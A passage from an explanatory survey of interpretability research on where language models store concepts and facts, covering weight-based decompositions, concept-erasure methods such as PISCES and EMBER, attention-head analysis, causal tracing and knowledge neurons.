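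Ablation tests the channels without relying on descriptions. If **v** has length one, removing it from **w** leaves **w** − (**w** · **v**)**v**. When the researchers removed the channel assigned to a text, the neuron's activation on that text fell almost to zero, while removing other channels barely changed it. Removing **v** lowers the neuron's dot product with the stream **x** by (**w** · **v**)(**x** · **v**), and the researchers had assigned each text to the channel with the largest **x** · **v**, so part of this contrast is expected. This does not guarantee that one channel accounts for nearly all of the activation, so the size of the effect is still informative.

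For value vectors, the team used Patchscopes, a technique that uses a model to generate text from a vector. They gave the model a prompt with a pattern of repeated words, replaced the last word's representation with a much enlarged value vector, and recorded the output. Removing a channel from the value vector reduced the share of that channel's tokens in the output by 87 to 90%. Removing a different channel raised that share by 14 to 24% on average, with wide variation. This shows that the model can decode the channels separately when the vector stands alone at high strength. The test does not measure the effect of removing a channel in a normal run, where the vector is one small term among thousands.

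### Descriptions of whole neurons

Researchers often describe a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and having a language model summarise them. Avrahamy and colleagues compared such descriptions with ones that combine 25 channels from a neuron's gate vector and 25 from its input vector. The stronger activation-based method, MaxAct++, generates several candidate descriptions and keeps the one that best predicts the neuron's activations. Another method in the comparison combined top-activating texts with the neuron's ordinary token lists. For 150 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judged which of two descriptions better explained why a given text activated the neuron.

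ROTATE's descriptions beat those from the two methods they were compared with in nearly all settings. Their advantage over MaxAct++ was largest on texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63 to 69% of comparisons. On the top 100 texts, they were roughly level with the method that used both texts and token lists. The researchers argue that this is because a description based on extreme activations fits those activations well but misses what the neuron does at moderate strength, whereas a weight vector is the same at every strength.

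The judging rules also favoured broad descriptions, because a description was supposed to win if any of its themes fitted the text, with no penalty for themes that didn't. ROTATE's descriptions tend to list many themes. One of them lists sleep, dreaming, returning, bursting, central locations, hanging and code that filters arrays. It beat a rival description about sleep on a text of C++ code for looking up a host name. A fairer test would also count how often each description wrongly predicts that a neuron will fire.

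ROTATE can find only directions that align with the vocabulary. According to the study's appendix, it misses neurons that regulate the model's confidence and features that track position. Its results also vary by layer. When the researchers tested more layers, completeness fell to 36% in layer 8 of Llama and 37% in layer 24 of Gemma.

### Editing a concept out of many value vectors

ROTATE decomposes each neuron separately, so finding every neuron that contributes to the concept of Harry Potter would mean matching channels across thousands of neurons. An SAE makes that search easier because it has one dictionary for a whole layer. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* presents PISCES, a method that uses an SAE dictionary to remove a concept from all the value vectors that carry it.

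PISCES uses SAEs that other researchers had trained on the outputs of MLP layers. Those outputs are weighted sums of value vectors, so one can pass a single value vector through the SAE to measure how strongly it contains each feature. This is a reasonable extension, but the SAE learned its features from sums of many value vectors and may not split single ones as well.

To erase Greek culture from Gemma 2 2B, for example, the researchers proceed as follows:

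1. They choose a few words that mark the concept, here "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and add variants and tokens with similar embeddings.
2. They project every SAE feature into the vocabulary and keep those with several of these words at the top or bottom of the list. A person then discards mixed features. One with "Greek", "Greeks" and "grecque" stayed, while one that also listed Italians, Americans and Egyptians did not. The researchers also drop any feature whose removal harms general knowledge.
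3. They pass all the value vectors through the SAE and select those that contain a chosen feature strongly, relative to the highest value found for that feature.
4. In each selected vector, they replace the feature's value with a large negative one, rebuild the vector and put it back into the model.

PISCES combines static and activation-based methods. Its features come from activations, since training the SAE requires running the model on a large amount of text. Choosing features by their token lists and finding the value vectors that contain them are static steps. The edit changes the weights permanently, but its sign depends on activations. Some neurons have negative activations on text about the concept, so the researchers run the model on such text to find each neuron's usual sign.

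The researchers tested the method on 11 concepts. Six were well-known topics such as Harry Potter, golf and ancient Rome, and five were sensitive ones such as guns and gambling. For each concept, the models answered 50 questions about it and further questions about similar subjects, which for Harry Potter could be *The Lord of the Rings* or Marvel. The researchers then trained the edited models on texts about the concept, after removing sentences that contained the answers, and asked the questions again. If the models then answer correctly, most of those answers must still have been in the weights.

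The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the original model's. AlphaEdit, like MEMIT, edits individual facts, while ELM trains a small addition to the weights.

| Method | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar subjects | Gemma: after relearning | Llama: concept | Llama: similar subjects | Llama: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 58.7 | 100.8 |
| AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 79.5 | 73.6 | 77.2 | 102.3 |
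| ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 85.4 | 21.2 | 71.1 | 103.1 |
| RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 79.4 | 8.3 | 86.7 | 93.2 |
| PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 51.5 | 7.7 | 87.6 | 65.4 |

PISCES has the best figure in every column, but some differences are too small to matter. In Llama, it barely beat RMU on the concept and on similar subjects, and its real advantage was that less knowledge came back after relearning. In Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning equally well but badly damaged the model's answers on other subjects. Even with PISCES, over half of the original accuracy returned in Gemma and almost two thirds in Llama, so much of the knowledge had survived the edit.

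Low accuracy after the edit is poor evidence that the edited vectors had held all the knowledge, because the edit does more than remove a feature. It replaces the feature's value with a negative one, so the edited neuron writes the opposite of the concept. The researchers tried strengths from 4 to 50 times the feature's highest value in any value vector. At such strengths, a few neurons can outweigh others that still promote the concept.

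The answers also suggest that the model lost access to the concept's words. When asked where the ball must go on a golf course, the edited Gemma replied that on a pool table the place is called the pocket. When asked about the main active compound in cannabis, it named a compound in "cannibal". It gave the name of Draco Malfoy's father as Lionel instead of Lucius. These answers are more fluent than the fragments Llama produced after Hong and colleagues added noise, but a model that no longer produces a concept's words may still encode the facts about it.

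### When the dictionary lacks the concept

PISCES depends on the SAE having features for the right concept. A search for uranium in Gemma found seven features, with top tokens such as "nuclear", "nuke" and "radioactive". These fit a broader subject than uranium, and after the edit to erase uranium, the model kept 36.8% of its accuracy on uranium questions. For golf, where nine features clearly matched the concept, it kept only 3.8% of its accuracy on golf questions.

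Across the 11 concepts, accuracy after editing tended to be lower when the features were better matched (a correlation of −0.72). Ancient Rome was an exception, because accuracy fell to 2.7% even though only two of its four features matched. Editing more features tended to cause more side effects. Guns required editing 17 features, and accuracy on similar subjects fell to 64.5%. The researchers attribute this to small errors that accumulate whenever the SAE rebuilds a vector.

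The uranium result shows only that the search found no uranium-specific feature in this SAE; Gemma may still have a specific representation of uranium. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* lists this dependence on the SAE as a limitation, along with the unreliability of vocabulary projection in early layers and the possibility that attention stores some of the knowledge. Its estimate that PISCES needs no more computation than rival methods excludes training the SAEs, so the method needs little computation only when trained SAEs are already available.

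### Splitting weight matrices into components

ROTATE and PISCES both start from the neuron and divide its vectors. Parameter decomposition starts from the weight matrix and doesn't assume that neurons are the right units. It writes each matrix as a sum of simple components, W ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …. Each component reads how much of its input lies along **v** and writes that amount in the direction **u**. (Here **v** is not a value vector.) An MLP's output matrix can already be written this way, with each component reading one neuron's activation and writing that neuron's value vector. Parameter decomposition looks for components that each do one job, even if a component draws on many neurons.

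*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes the first two versions. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. Its components must add up to the original network, and training favours solutions in which only a few components matter for each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition followed the same year and reduced the computation needed by using components of the simple form above. It also trains a second network to predict how important each component is for a given input.

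In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a third version to a complete but small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters. During training, their method weakens components it predicts are unimportant and requires the model's output to stay the same. Some of these ablations are random, and others are adversarial, meaning an optimiser searches for the combination that does the most harm. Without the adversarial ablations, two components that cancel each other could both look unimportant, because removing them together changes nothing.

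Decomposing 24 matrices produced about 10,000 active components, of which an average of 205 mattered at any one token. Keeping only the components judged important made the model substantially worse. It predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training, depending on the cut-off for importance. In the adversarial test, ablating the worst combination of supposedly unimportant components changed the output moderately when the search ran for 20 optimisation steps, but drastically when it ran for 160. The method had therefore not fully isolated what the model needs for each input.

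It is also uncertain whether the approach works on larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. They gave a language model four texts on which one component was active and one text on which another was active, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 37% of the time for GPT-2, 20% for Gemma and 22% for Qwen, compared with 20% for random guessing. The tests may not show the approach at its best, because the researchers developed a competing method and decomposed single matrices rather than whole models.

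Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone do not determine how a matrix should be split into components. The same matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, just as 10 is both 6 + 4 and 7 + 3, and we cannot tell from the matrix which sum matches what the model does. ROTATE chooses among these sums by preferring directions that align with the vocabulary. Cao and colleagues instead use activations, training an SAE-like dictionary and the weight components together so that each component is active exactly when its feature is. Their method also requires the components to reproduce the matrix's own output, not only the model's final output. On the odd-one-out test, it scored 68%, 62% and 57% for the three models.

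In one example of parameter decomposition, a component of the input matrix of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small was active on text about NBC, ABC and Fox. It interacted strongly with a component of the layer's output matrix that wrote to features for news in general. This shows how weights can turn specific names into a broader concept, which a neuron's token list cannot show. But this is a selected example, and finding the components required training on the model's activations, so parameter decomposition is not a static method even though it studies weights.

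### Single weights in sparse models

Another option is to train models whose weights are easier to read. Training a weight-sparse transformer forces nearly all of its weights to zero, so each neuron keeps only a few connections. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether the remaining weights can be described one at a time. They studied a Python code model with about 99% of its weights at zero, a simple-story model with about 98% at zero, and two ordinary, dense models.

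The researchers set each sampled weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed short conditions for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a condition, they switched the weight on only where the condition held, and then only where it did not. The first test had to restore at least 75% of the weight's effect, and the second at most 25%. The condition also had to hold at no more than half of all positions, which ruled out conditions that were true almost everywhere.

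According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a short description that works, but the share depends on how strict the test is. On a single set of new text, 35.3% of nonzero weights in the sparse code model and 17.2% in the sparse story model passed, compared with 9.0% and 5.0% in the dense models. When descriptions had to work reliably over ten sets of new text, the figures fell to 15.0% and 9.6% for the sparse models and 1.5% and 0.4% for the dense ones. The relative gap is wider under the strict test, so sparse training does seem to make single weights more readable, although most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable description.

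The successful descriptions can reveal detail that isn't visible in a neuron's overall activation. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the descriptions of its nine input weights distinguish single digits, two-digit numbers and three-digit numbers. In the story model, a neuron that appears to detect speech verbs has some input weights that respond to "said" and "whispered" and others that lower its activation on "thought" and "believed".

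These descriptions specify when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Most of them test for particular tokens, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the format of the descriptions cannot express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. A weight that helped the model recall facts about Harry Potter across many different wordings would probably count as unreadable. Existing large models are dense, so before researchers could read single weights, they would have to find a better basis for these models' parameters or train new, sparse models.

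## Do attention heads and embedding tables store concepts too?

Most static searches examine only the MLP layers. Nearly all the other weights are in the attention heads and the embedding table. Armengol-Estapé and colleagues also tried their embedding search on attention weights, but got weaker results than for MLP keys. Other static methods make better use of a head's structure.

### Turning a head into a table of word pairs

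An attention head has four weight matrices, called query, key, value and output. (The key and value matrices are different from the key and value vectors of an MLP neuron.) The query and key matrices determine how much weight the head gives to earlier positions when it processes the current one. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from those positions. The model applies the value and output matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, so their product acts as a single matrix, W_VO. If the head gives an earlier position the attention weight α, and the stream there is **x** (a row of numbers), the head adds α**x**W_VO to the stream at the current position.

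Dar and colleagues turn this matrix into a table with one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The entry for tokens s and t is

M(s, t) = **e**(s) W_VO **e**(t)ᵀ

An attention head can be described by a table with one entry for each ordered pair of tokens (s, t). The entry is how much the head raises the score of t when it attends fully to a position that contains only the embedding of s. For GPT-2, the table has about 2.5 billion entries.

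Suppose the stream has three dimensions. The first two identify a country, and the third is 1 for the country's name and −1 for its capital. France is then (1, 0, 1), Egypt (0, 1, 1), Paris (1, 0, −1) and Cairo (0, 1, −1). If a head's W_VO reverses the sign of the third number and leaves the others alone, it turns France into (1, 0, −1). The dot products with the four embeddings give the first row of the table:

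| Attended token | France | Egypt | Paris | Cairo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| Egypt | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The right capital scores highest in both rows, although the matrix contains nothing specific to France or Egypt. The link between each country and its capital comes from the embeddings.

The query and key matrices give a second table in the same way. Its entries measure how strongly a position with one token attends to a position with another.

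Dar and colleagues picked a few of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium by hand and listed the 50 highest-scoring pairs for each. The geographical lists include Indonesia and Jakarta, but also Korea and Koreans, and Turkey and "oglu", a common ending of Turkish surnames. Other heads pair parts of words, or pair words about women with women's names. The query-key tables contain pairs such as "tonight" and "Friday". These examples show that some heads have readable tables, but not how many do or whether the model uses those heads in the way the tables suggest.

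### Scoring every head for a relation

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) introduces MAPS, a method that scores every head in a model for a chosen relation. For each pair in a list of token pairs, such as France and Paris, MAPS checks whether the second token has one of the k highest scores in the first token's row. A head's relation score is the share of pairs that pass. Elhelo and Geva used k = 10 for most relations, and 25 in Llama 3.1, whose larger vocabulary has more variants of the same word. To find heads that suppress a relation, they looked at the lowest scores instead.

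A head counts as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%. On the 43 country-capital pairs used for GPT-2 xl, that means getting at least seven right. Because this is a low bar, the researchers also scored random matrices with the same mean and spread as the real ones. In five of the six models, no random matrix passed for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices passed, compared with 250 of the 1,200 real heads.

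MAPS found 60 heads that map countries to their capitals in GPT-2 xl, 26 in Llama 3.1 70B and five in Llama 3.1 8B. The best head in Pythia 12B had the right capital in its top ten for 97% of countries. Some relations had far fewer heads. Only one head in Llama 3.1 8B linked products to their makers, and five of the six models had none that linked words to their homophones. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads with a known relation handled relations from more than one category, such as factual knowledge and grammar.

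### Checking the scores against the running model

To test whether heads behave as their tables predict, Elhelo and Geva ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output at the last token into the vocabulary. They measured how often the expected token, here "London", was in the top k. In the smaller Llama, the correlation between this rate and the static score was 0.85 for country to capital but only 0.45 for occupation to workplace. Some agreement is unavoidable because both scores use the same W_VO and differ mainly in the vector it is applied to.

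As a stronger test, the researchers ablated the highest-scoring heads by zeroing their outputs at the last token of a question, and compared the drop in accuracy with that from ablating the same number of random heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Pythia 12B. The control columns show accuracy on other relations before and after ablating the target relation's heads.

| Relation | Heads above 15% | Intact | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Control, intact | Control, relation heads removed |
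|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 31 | 97 | 0 | 95 | 89 | 90 |
| Country to language | 30 | 100 | 8 | 96 | 89 | 89 |
| Object to category | 19 | 78 | 39 | 68 | 90 | 87 |
| Adjective to comparative | 28 | 91 | 20 | 82 | 92 | 63 |
| Year to next year | 22 | 92 | 0 | 87 | 83 | 79 |

The model evidently needs these heads to name capitals. But the researchers removed up to 150 heads per relation, including many below the 15% threshold, so the 31 heads in the first row may not account for the loss on their own. They also chose control relations that shared few heads with the target, which makes the damage look more specific to the target. In the Llama models, the losses were often smaller, but they still exceeded the random and control losses in 9 of 11 relations.

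In two smaller GPT-2 models, MAPS also recovered all the heads that earlier activation-based studies had identified as copying names or producing capitals. It found another 25 and 46 heads with similar tables. These extra heads may be active on other kinds of prompt, or may never matter, because W_VO does not determine when a head attends to a country's name.

A list of relations chosen in advance misses any relation not on it, so Elhelo and Geva also started from the heads. For each head in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B, they took the 30 tokens whose embeddings W_VO lengthens by the largest factor, and gave GPT-4o the top five entries in each token's row. GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the heads. In a study with human judges, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether a head had a pattern. In a sample of 107 heads with a pattern, only 38% of the patterns concerned meaning. The rest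 concerned grammar, word completion or simple operations such as capitalising "water".

### Singular value decomposition

A table of billions of entries is awkward to read, and singular value decomposition (SVD) offers a shorter summary of a matrix. Like parameter decomposition, it writes a matrix as a sum

W = σ₁**u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + σ₂**u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads along **u** and writes along **v**, scaled by its singular value σ. The terms are ordered from largest σ to smallest, and the **u** vectors are perpendicular to one another, as are the **v** vectors. A head in GPT-2 medium has at most 64 terms. Vocabulary projection turns each **v** into a list of words.

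Elhelo and Geva report that Millidge and Black (2022) had a language model interpret such lists for both attention heads and MLP matrices. SVD can therefore find readable directions that match no single neuron, and it requires no training. Elhelo and Geva object that reading the directions separately leaves out the mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, a reader who sees a list of capitals cannot tell whether the head produces them from countries or copies them from earlier in the text.

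The directions are also less stable than the formula suggests. As with gated neurons, the signs are arbitrary, so either end of a word list could appear at the top. When two singular values are close, a tiny change in the weights can rotate their directions. For example, the singular directions of a matrix with 2 and 1.99 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere lie along the two axes, but changing both zeros to 0.01 turns them by about 32 degrees. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.SVDInterpreter*, the documentation for a tool that computes these directions, notes that numerical instability makes them inconsistent across devices.

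Superposition is also a problem for SVD. In the earlier example of three colours arranged as a triangle in a plane, SVD would return two perpendicular directions, so it could not recover all three colours.

Looking only at the largest singular values may also miss useful information. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025) finds that among both the smallest and the largest singular values of trained transformers, there are clear departures from what random matrices would produce. The corresponding directions overlap with important directions in the model's activations. Researchers still use SVD despite these problems. *Beyond Components* (2025) uses it to separate independent computations inside a single head, and *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (2026) proposes it for MLP layers as an alternative to training SAEs.

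### Finding heads from their outputs

MAPS needs a relation that token pairs can express, which rules out many concepts. In *From Concepts to Components*, Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025) instead start with a concept direction and look for heads whose outputs align with it. In one set of experiments, they took the direction from an SAE feature for "dog", "San Francisco", yelling or French. They ran Gemma 2 2B on about 100 texts that strongly activated the feature and averaged the cosine similarity between each head's output and the direction. For all four concepts, five of the model's 208 heads stood out.

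They tested these heads by reversing them, which means multiplying their outputs by −1. With the "French" heads reversed, the share of answers in French to 3,188 French questions fell from 85% to 1.7%. These heads were all in the later layers, which fits other evidence that the output language is determined late in the model. With the "dog" heads reversed, the model named the hummingbird as the animal best known for barking. With the "San Francisco" heads reversed, its list of Californian cities included New York and London, so the damage extended beyond San Francisco.

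Reversing a head's output is a harsher test than removing it, because the head then writes the opposite of what it normally writes. The cosine also ignores the output's size, so a head with almost no influence could score highly. Most importantly, the texts already contain the concept. A head that copies "dog" from an earlier word would score as well as one whose weights supply the association with barking. The search therefore finds heads that carry a concept on the chosen texts, whereas MAPS finds heads that could produce a relation if they attended to the right token.

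### Removing a concept from the embedding table

The toy head produced the right capitals because the embeddings already linked them to their countries. Real embeddings may contain similar links, and editing the MLP layers leaves them in place. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspected that this is one reason why models can relearn supposedly erased concepts. Their method, EMBER, applies the same idea as PISCES to the embedding table, splitting vectors into features and removing those that belong to the concept:

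1. Collect 300 sentences about the concept and 300 neutral ones from Wikipedia, and take the embeddings of all the tokens in them.
2. Approximate each embedding as a sum of shared features, 100 in Gemma 2 2B and 200 in Llama 3.1 8B. Each feature may contribute to only 1% of the tokens.
3. Keep features that contribute on average more than twice as much to tokens found only in the concept sentences as to tokens found only in the neutral ones. A language model then checks that their tokens fit the concept.
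4. Subtract the chosen features from the embeddings of the concept's tokens, multiplied by a strength δ.

The method uses text to choose tokens but finds the features without running the model. For Harry Potter, it found one feature in each model. It edited at most 174 embeddings for each of 18 concepts.

Suslik and colleagues tested EMBER alone and together with methods that edit the MLP layers, including RMU and CRISP. CRISP trains a model to suppress SAE features that are active on text about the concept. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The relearning test works as it did for PISCES.

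| Edit | Gemma: concept | Gemma: similar subjects | Gemma: after relearning | Llama: concept | Llama: similar subjects | Llama: after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 89.2 | – | 84.4 | 92.4 | – |
| RMU | 43.4 | 72.4 | 56 | 22.8 | 78.0 | 70 |
| RMU and EMBER | 29.9 | 80.8 | 47 | 22.2 | 81.6 | 47 |
| CRISP | 32.9 | 70.9 | 55 | 36.9 | 76.6 | 76 |
| CRISP and EMBER | 29.2 | 82.0 | 42 | 26.9 | 79.2 | 52 |

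The clearest case is RMU in Llama, where accuracy fell to chance with or without EMBER, but relearning brought it back to 70% without EMBER and only 47% with it. The lowest accuracy after relearning in Llama was 35%, when EMBER was combined with a third MLP method.

The researchers conclude that embeddings hold concept knowledge that MLP edits miss, but one of their baselines is a reason for caution. When they replaced the same tokens' embeddings with the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, Llama answered 69.6% of the questions about the concept correctly, compared with 45.8% after EMBER alone. The replacement deletes everything specific to those tokens, so EMBER's larger effect can't come from deleting information alone. It probably comes from the strength δ, which the researchers chose from values between 0.5 and 200. A value of 1 would subtract exactly what the features contribute,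 while anything higher pushes the embedding in the opposite direction.

Editing a concept's embedding may therefore prevent its name from retrieving facts stored elsewhere in the model. Relearning the concept would then be harder because the model would first have to relearn the name. After one such combined edit, Gemma could still describe Prince Harry, but it asked for context when prompted for the main character in Harry Potter. This looks more like a failure to recognise the name than a loss of particular facts.

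EMBER also leaves the unembedding matrix intact, because in early experiments even small changes to it severely damaged the model's text. In a model with tied embeddings, such as Gemma, someone could undo the edit by copying that matrix back into the embedding layer.

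## How do activation-based methods locate a concept or a fact?

Researchers using activation-based methods typically give the model a prompt it completes correctly, change some of its activations during the run, and measure how the answer changes. This can test whether the model uses a component, while a static search can show only that a weight vector resembles a concept. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known version, causal tracing, and applied it mainly to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters.

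### Causal tracing

The method compares three runs on the same prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as usual, and the researchers save all its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell what the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the activation with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.

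If P(o) is the probability of the right answer o, then

total effect = P(o) in the clean run − P(o) in the corrupted run

indirect effect = P(o) in the restored run − P(o) in the corrupted run

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) gives an example with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.6, its indirect effect would be 0.599, or 65% of the total. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a grid showing where a clean activation is enough to bring back the answer.

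The noise has to be strong. Meng and colleagues used noise with three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings and averaged over ten random draws per prompt. With noise of one standard deviation, the corrupted run was too similar to the clean one for the method to work. The results changed little when they also corrupted the token after the subject.

### The early site and the late site

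Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. The table shows the average number of percentage points that each restoration recovered.

| Restored activations | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Points recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, one layer | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
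| MLP outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | 17 (centre) | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs, ten layers | Last of the prompt | 32 (centre) | 8.0 |

Activations mattered at two sites. The late site is in the upper layers at the last token of the prompt. This is expected, because the prediction is computed from the final activation at that token, so restoring that activation restores the answer completely. The early site is in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, before the model has processed "is in the city of". In "Space Needle", which the tokenizer splits into "Space", "Need" and "le", that token is "le".

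The size of the early effect is a little uncertain. The paper's main text gives 8.7 points for a single residual-stream activation, but its appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would make the effect 6.5 points.

The MLP layers seem to account for most of the effect at the early site. Meng and colleagues restored a clean activation at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Activations from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it. Holding the attention outputs fixed produced no such difference. This suggests that a low-layer activation identifies the subject, the MLPs use it to add facts about the subject, and a higher-layer activation already contains those facts. Meng and colleagues propose that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

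Individual facts can differ greatly from these averages. Restoring the best ten-layer group of MLP outputs for each prompt gave an average probability of 23.6%, close to the clean level, while always restoring the group centred on layer 17 at the last subject token gave 15.0%. Picking the best of many results exaggerates this gap, but some facts clearly do not follow the average pattern. In a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", the first word of the name. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the last word of the name, "Electric", did not matter.

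### Why a window of layers blurs the location

Restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten at once. They concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. Restoring ten layers together also makes the method less precise. A window centred on layer 17 covers layers 13 to 22, so a large effect shows only that something in that range matters.

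If layer 12 alone held the decisive information, every window containing it would recover the answer, so the plot would show a plateau from centre 7 to centre 16. Ten layers that each contributed a little would produce a broad hump, which would be hard to distinguish from the plateau in noisy data.

Windows also distort the results near the first and last layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, a ten-layer window centred on layer 1 can restore only layers 1 to 5, because there are no layers below layer 1. The window centred on layer 5 restores all of layers 1 to 10. Hase and colleagues found that the peaks for individual facts therefore clustered around layers 5 and 24, and moved towards the ends of the model when they used smaller windows. Larger windows also produced larger effects.

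Hase and colleagues used five-layer windows to locate 652 facts in GPT-J. For many facts, the effect peaked outside layers 4 to 9 (the range editing methods usually target), for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They called a fact concentrated if at most three other layers reached half the peak effect, and only 74 facts qualified. But a single decisive layer would normally fall within five neighbouring windows, so a fact that depended on it would not qualify. The count may therefore understate how many facts depend on only a few layers.

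### The same fact in different words

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, it should find the same place when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* includes a small test of this in GPT-2 XL, using the three prompts below, which all call for the answer "Paris".

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
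| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

For the Space Needle, the traced layer was 18 with one wording of the prompt and 14 with another. In both prompts, "Seattle" was already among the top ten tokens in the logit lens by layer 3, probably because both ended in "downtown", which the early layers matched with "Seattle". "Seattle" did not appear that early with a third wording, which had "downtown" near the start of the sentence. The right word can therefore appear for reasons that have little to do with the stored fact.

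These results come from a few examples, so the researchers describe them as a reason for further study. The traced layers also tended to fall in a similar region. A shift of four layers is small relative to Meng and colleagues' ten-layer windows, since windows centred on layers 12 and 16 share six layers, while those centred on layers 12 and 20 share only two. Tracing may be good enough to find a region, but it is a poor basis for choosing a single layer.

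### How a model recalls a fact

Causal tracing shows where a clean activation is sufficient to bring back the answer, but not how the information travels from the subject to the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts for each model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They describe recall in three steps:

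1. The early MLP layers enrich the last subject token with many facts and associations about the subject.
2. Attention brings information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last token of the prompt.
3. In higher layers, attention uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the enriched subject.

The researchers inferred the order of the steps using attention knockout, which blocks one token from attending to another. In GPT-2 XL, they set the relevant attention scores to minus infinity in nine consecutive layers at a time, so the softmax turned them into zero. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the right answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words cut the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect peaking in earlier layers. Relation information evidently reaches the last token before subject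 information. The researchers note that information can leak through other tokens before the blocked layers, so knockout can miss some routes.

For the enrichment step, they applied the logit lens to the last subject token and took the top 50 words. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the list for Iron Man included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the 50 appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's token embeddings. Removing ten consecutive early MLP layers at that token reduced the share by about 88%, while removing attention there reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is loose because it counts any associated word, whether or not the model could state a fact with it, but the difference between MLPs and attention is large.

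To study extraction, Geva and colleagues looked at what each layer writes to the last token. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update whose top word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's activations, so attention was not simply copying the most prominent word from the subject. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since replacing the subject's activations with those from early layers reduced the extraction rate by up to half.

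This account is consistent with Meng and colleagues' view that MLPs at the subject are important, but it extends the MLPs' role to earlier layers and gives attention a larger role. It also shows why "where is the fact?" has several reasonable answers. The MLPs supply information about Beats Music and the attention heads select "Apple" from it, so damage to either can remove the answer.

### Knowledge neurons

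Tracing an MLP layer leaves open which of its thousands of neurons matter. In BERT-base, which fills in blanks and has 36,864 neurons in 12 layers, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave every neuron a score for each fact. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, let P(z) be the probability of "Dublin" when the researchers fix one neuron's activation at z. If the neuron's normal activation is a, its attribution score is

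Attr = a × ∫₀¹ P′(ta) dt

where P′ is the slope of P. This technique, called integrated gradients, adds up the slopes as the activation rises from zero to its normal value. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 steps.

Summing the slopes matters because the slope at a single point can mislead. Suppose a neuron's normal activation is 3. Raising it from 0 to 1 lifts the probability of "Dublin" from 0.1 to 0.4, and raising it further has no effect. The slope at 3 is zero, so the neuron looks irrelevant, but its attribution score is 0.3. When only one neuron is varied, the integral equals P(a) − P(0), the probability lost by setting that neuron to zero.

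Some neurons with high scores may respond to grammar or to a particular phrase. To filter these out, the researchers used several wordings for each fact:

1. For each wording, keep the neurons that score at least 20% of the highest score.
2. Keep only neurons that pass in more than a set share of the wordings, initially 70%.
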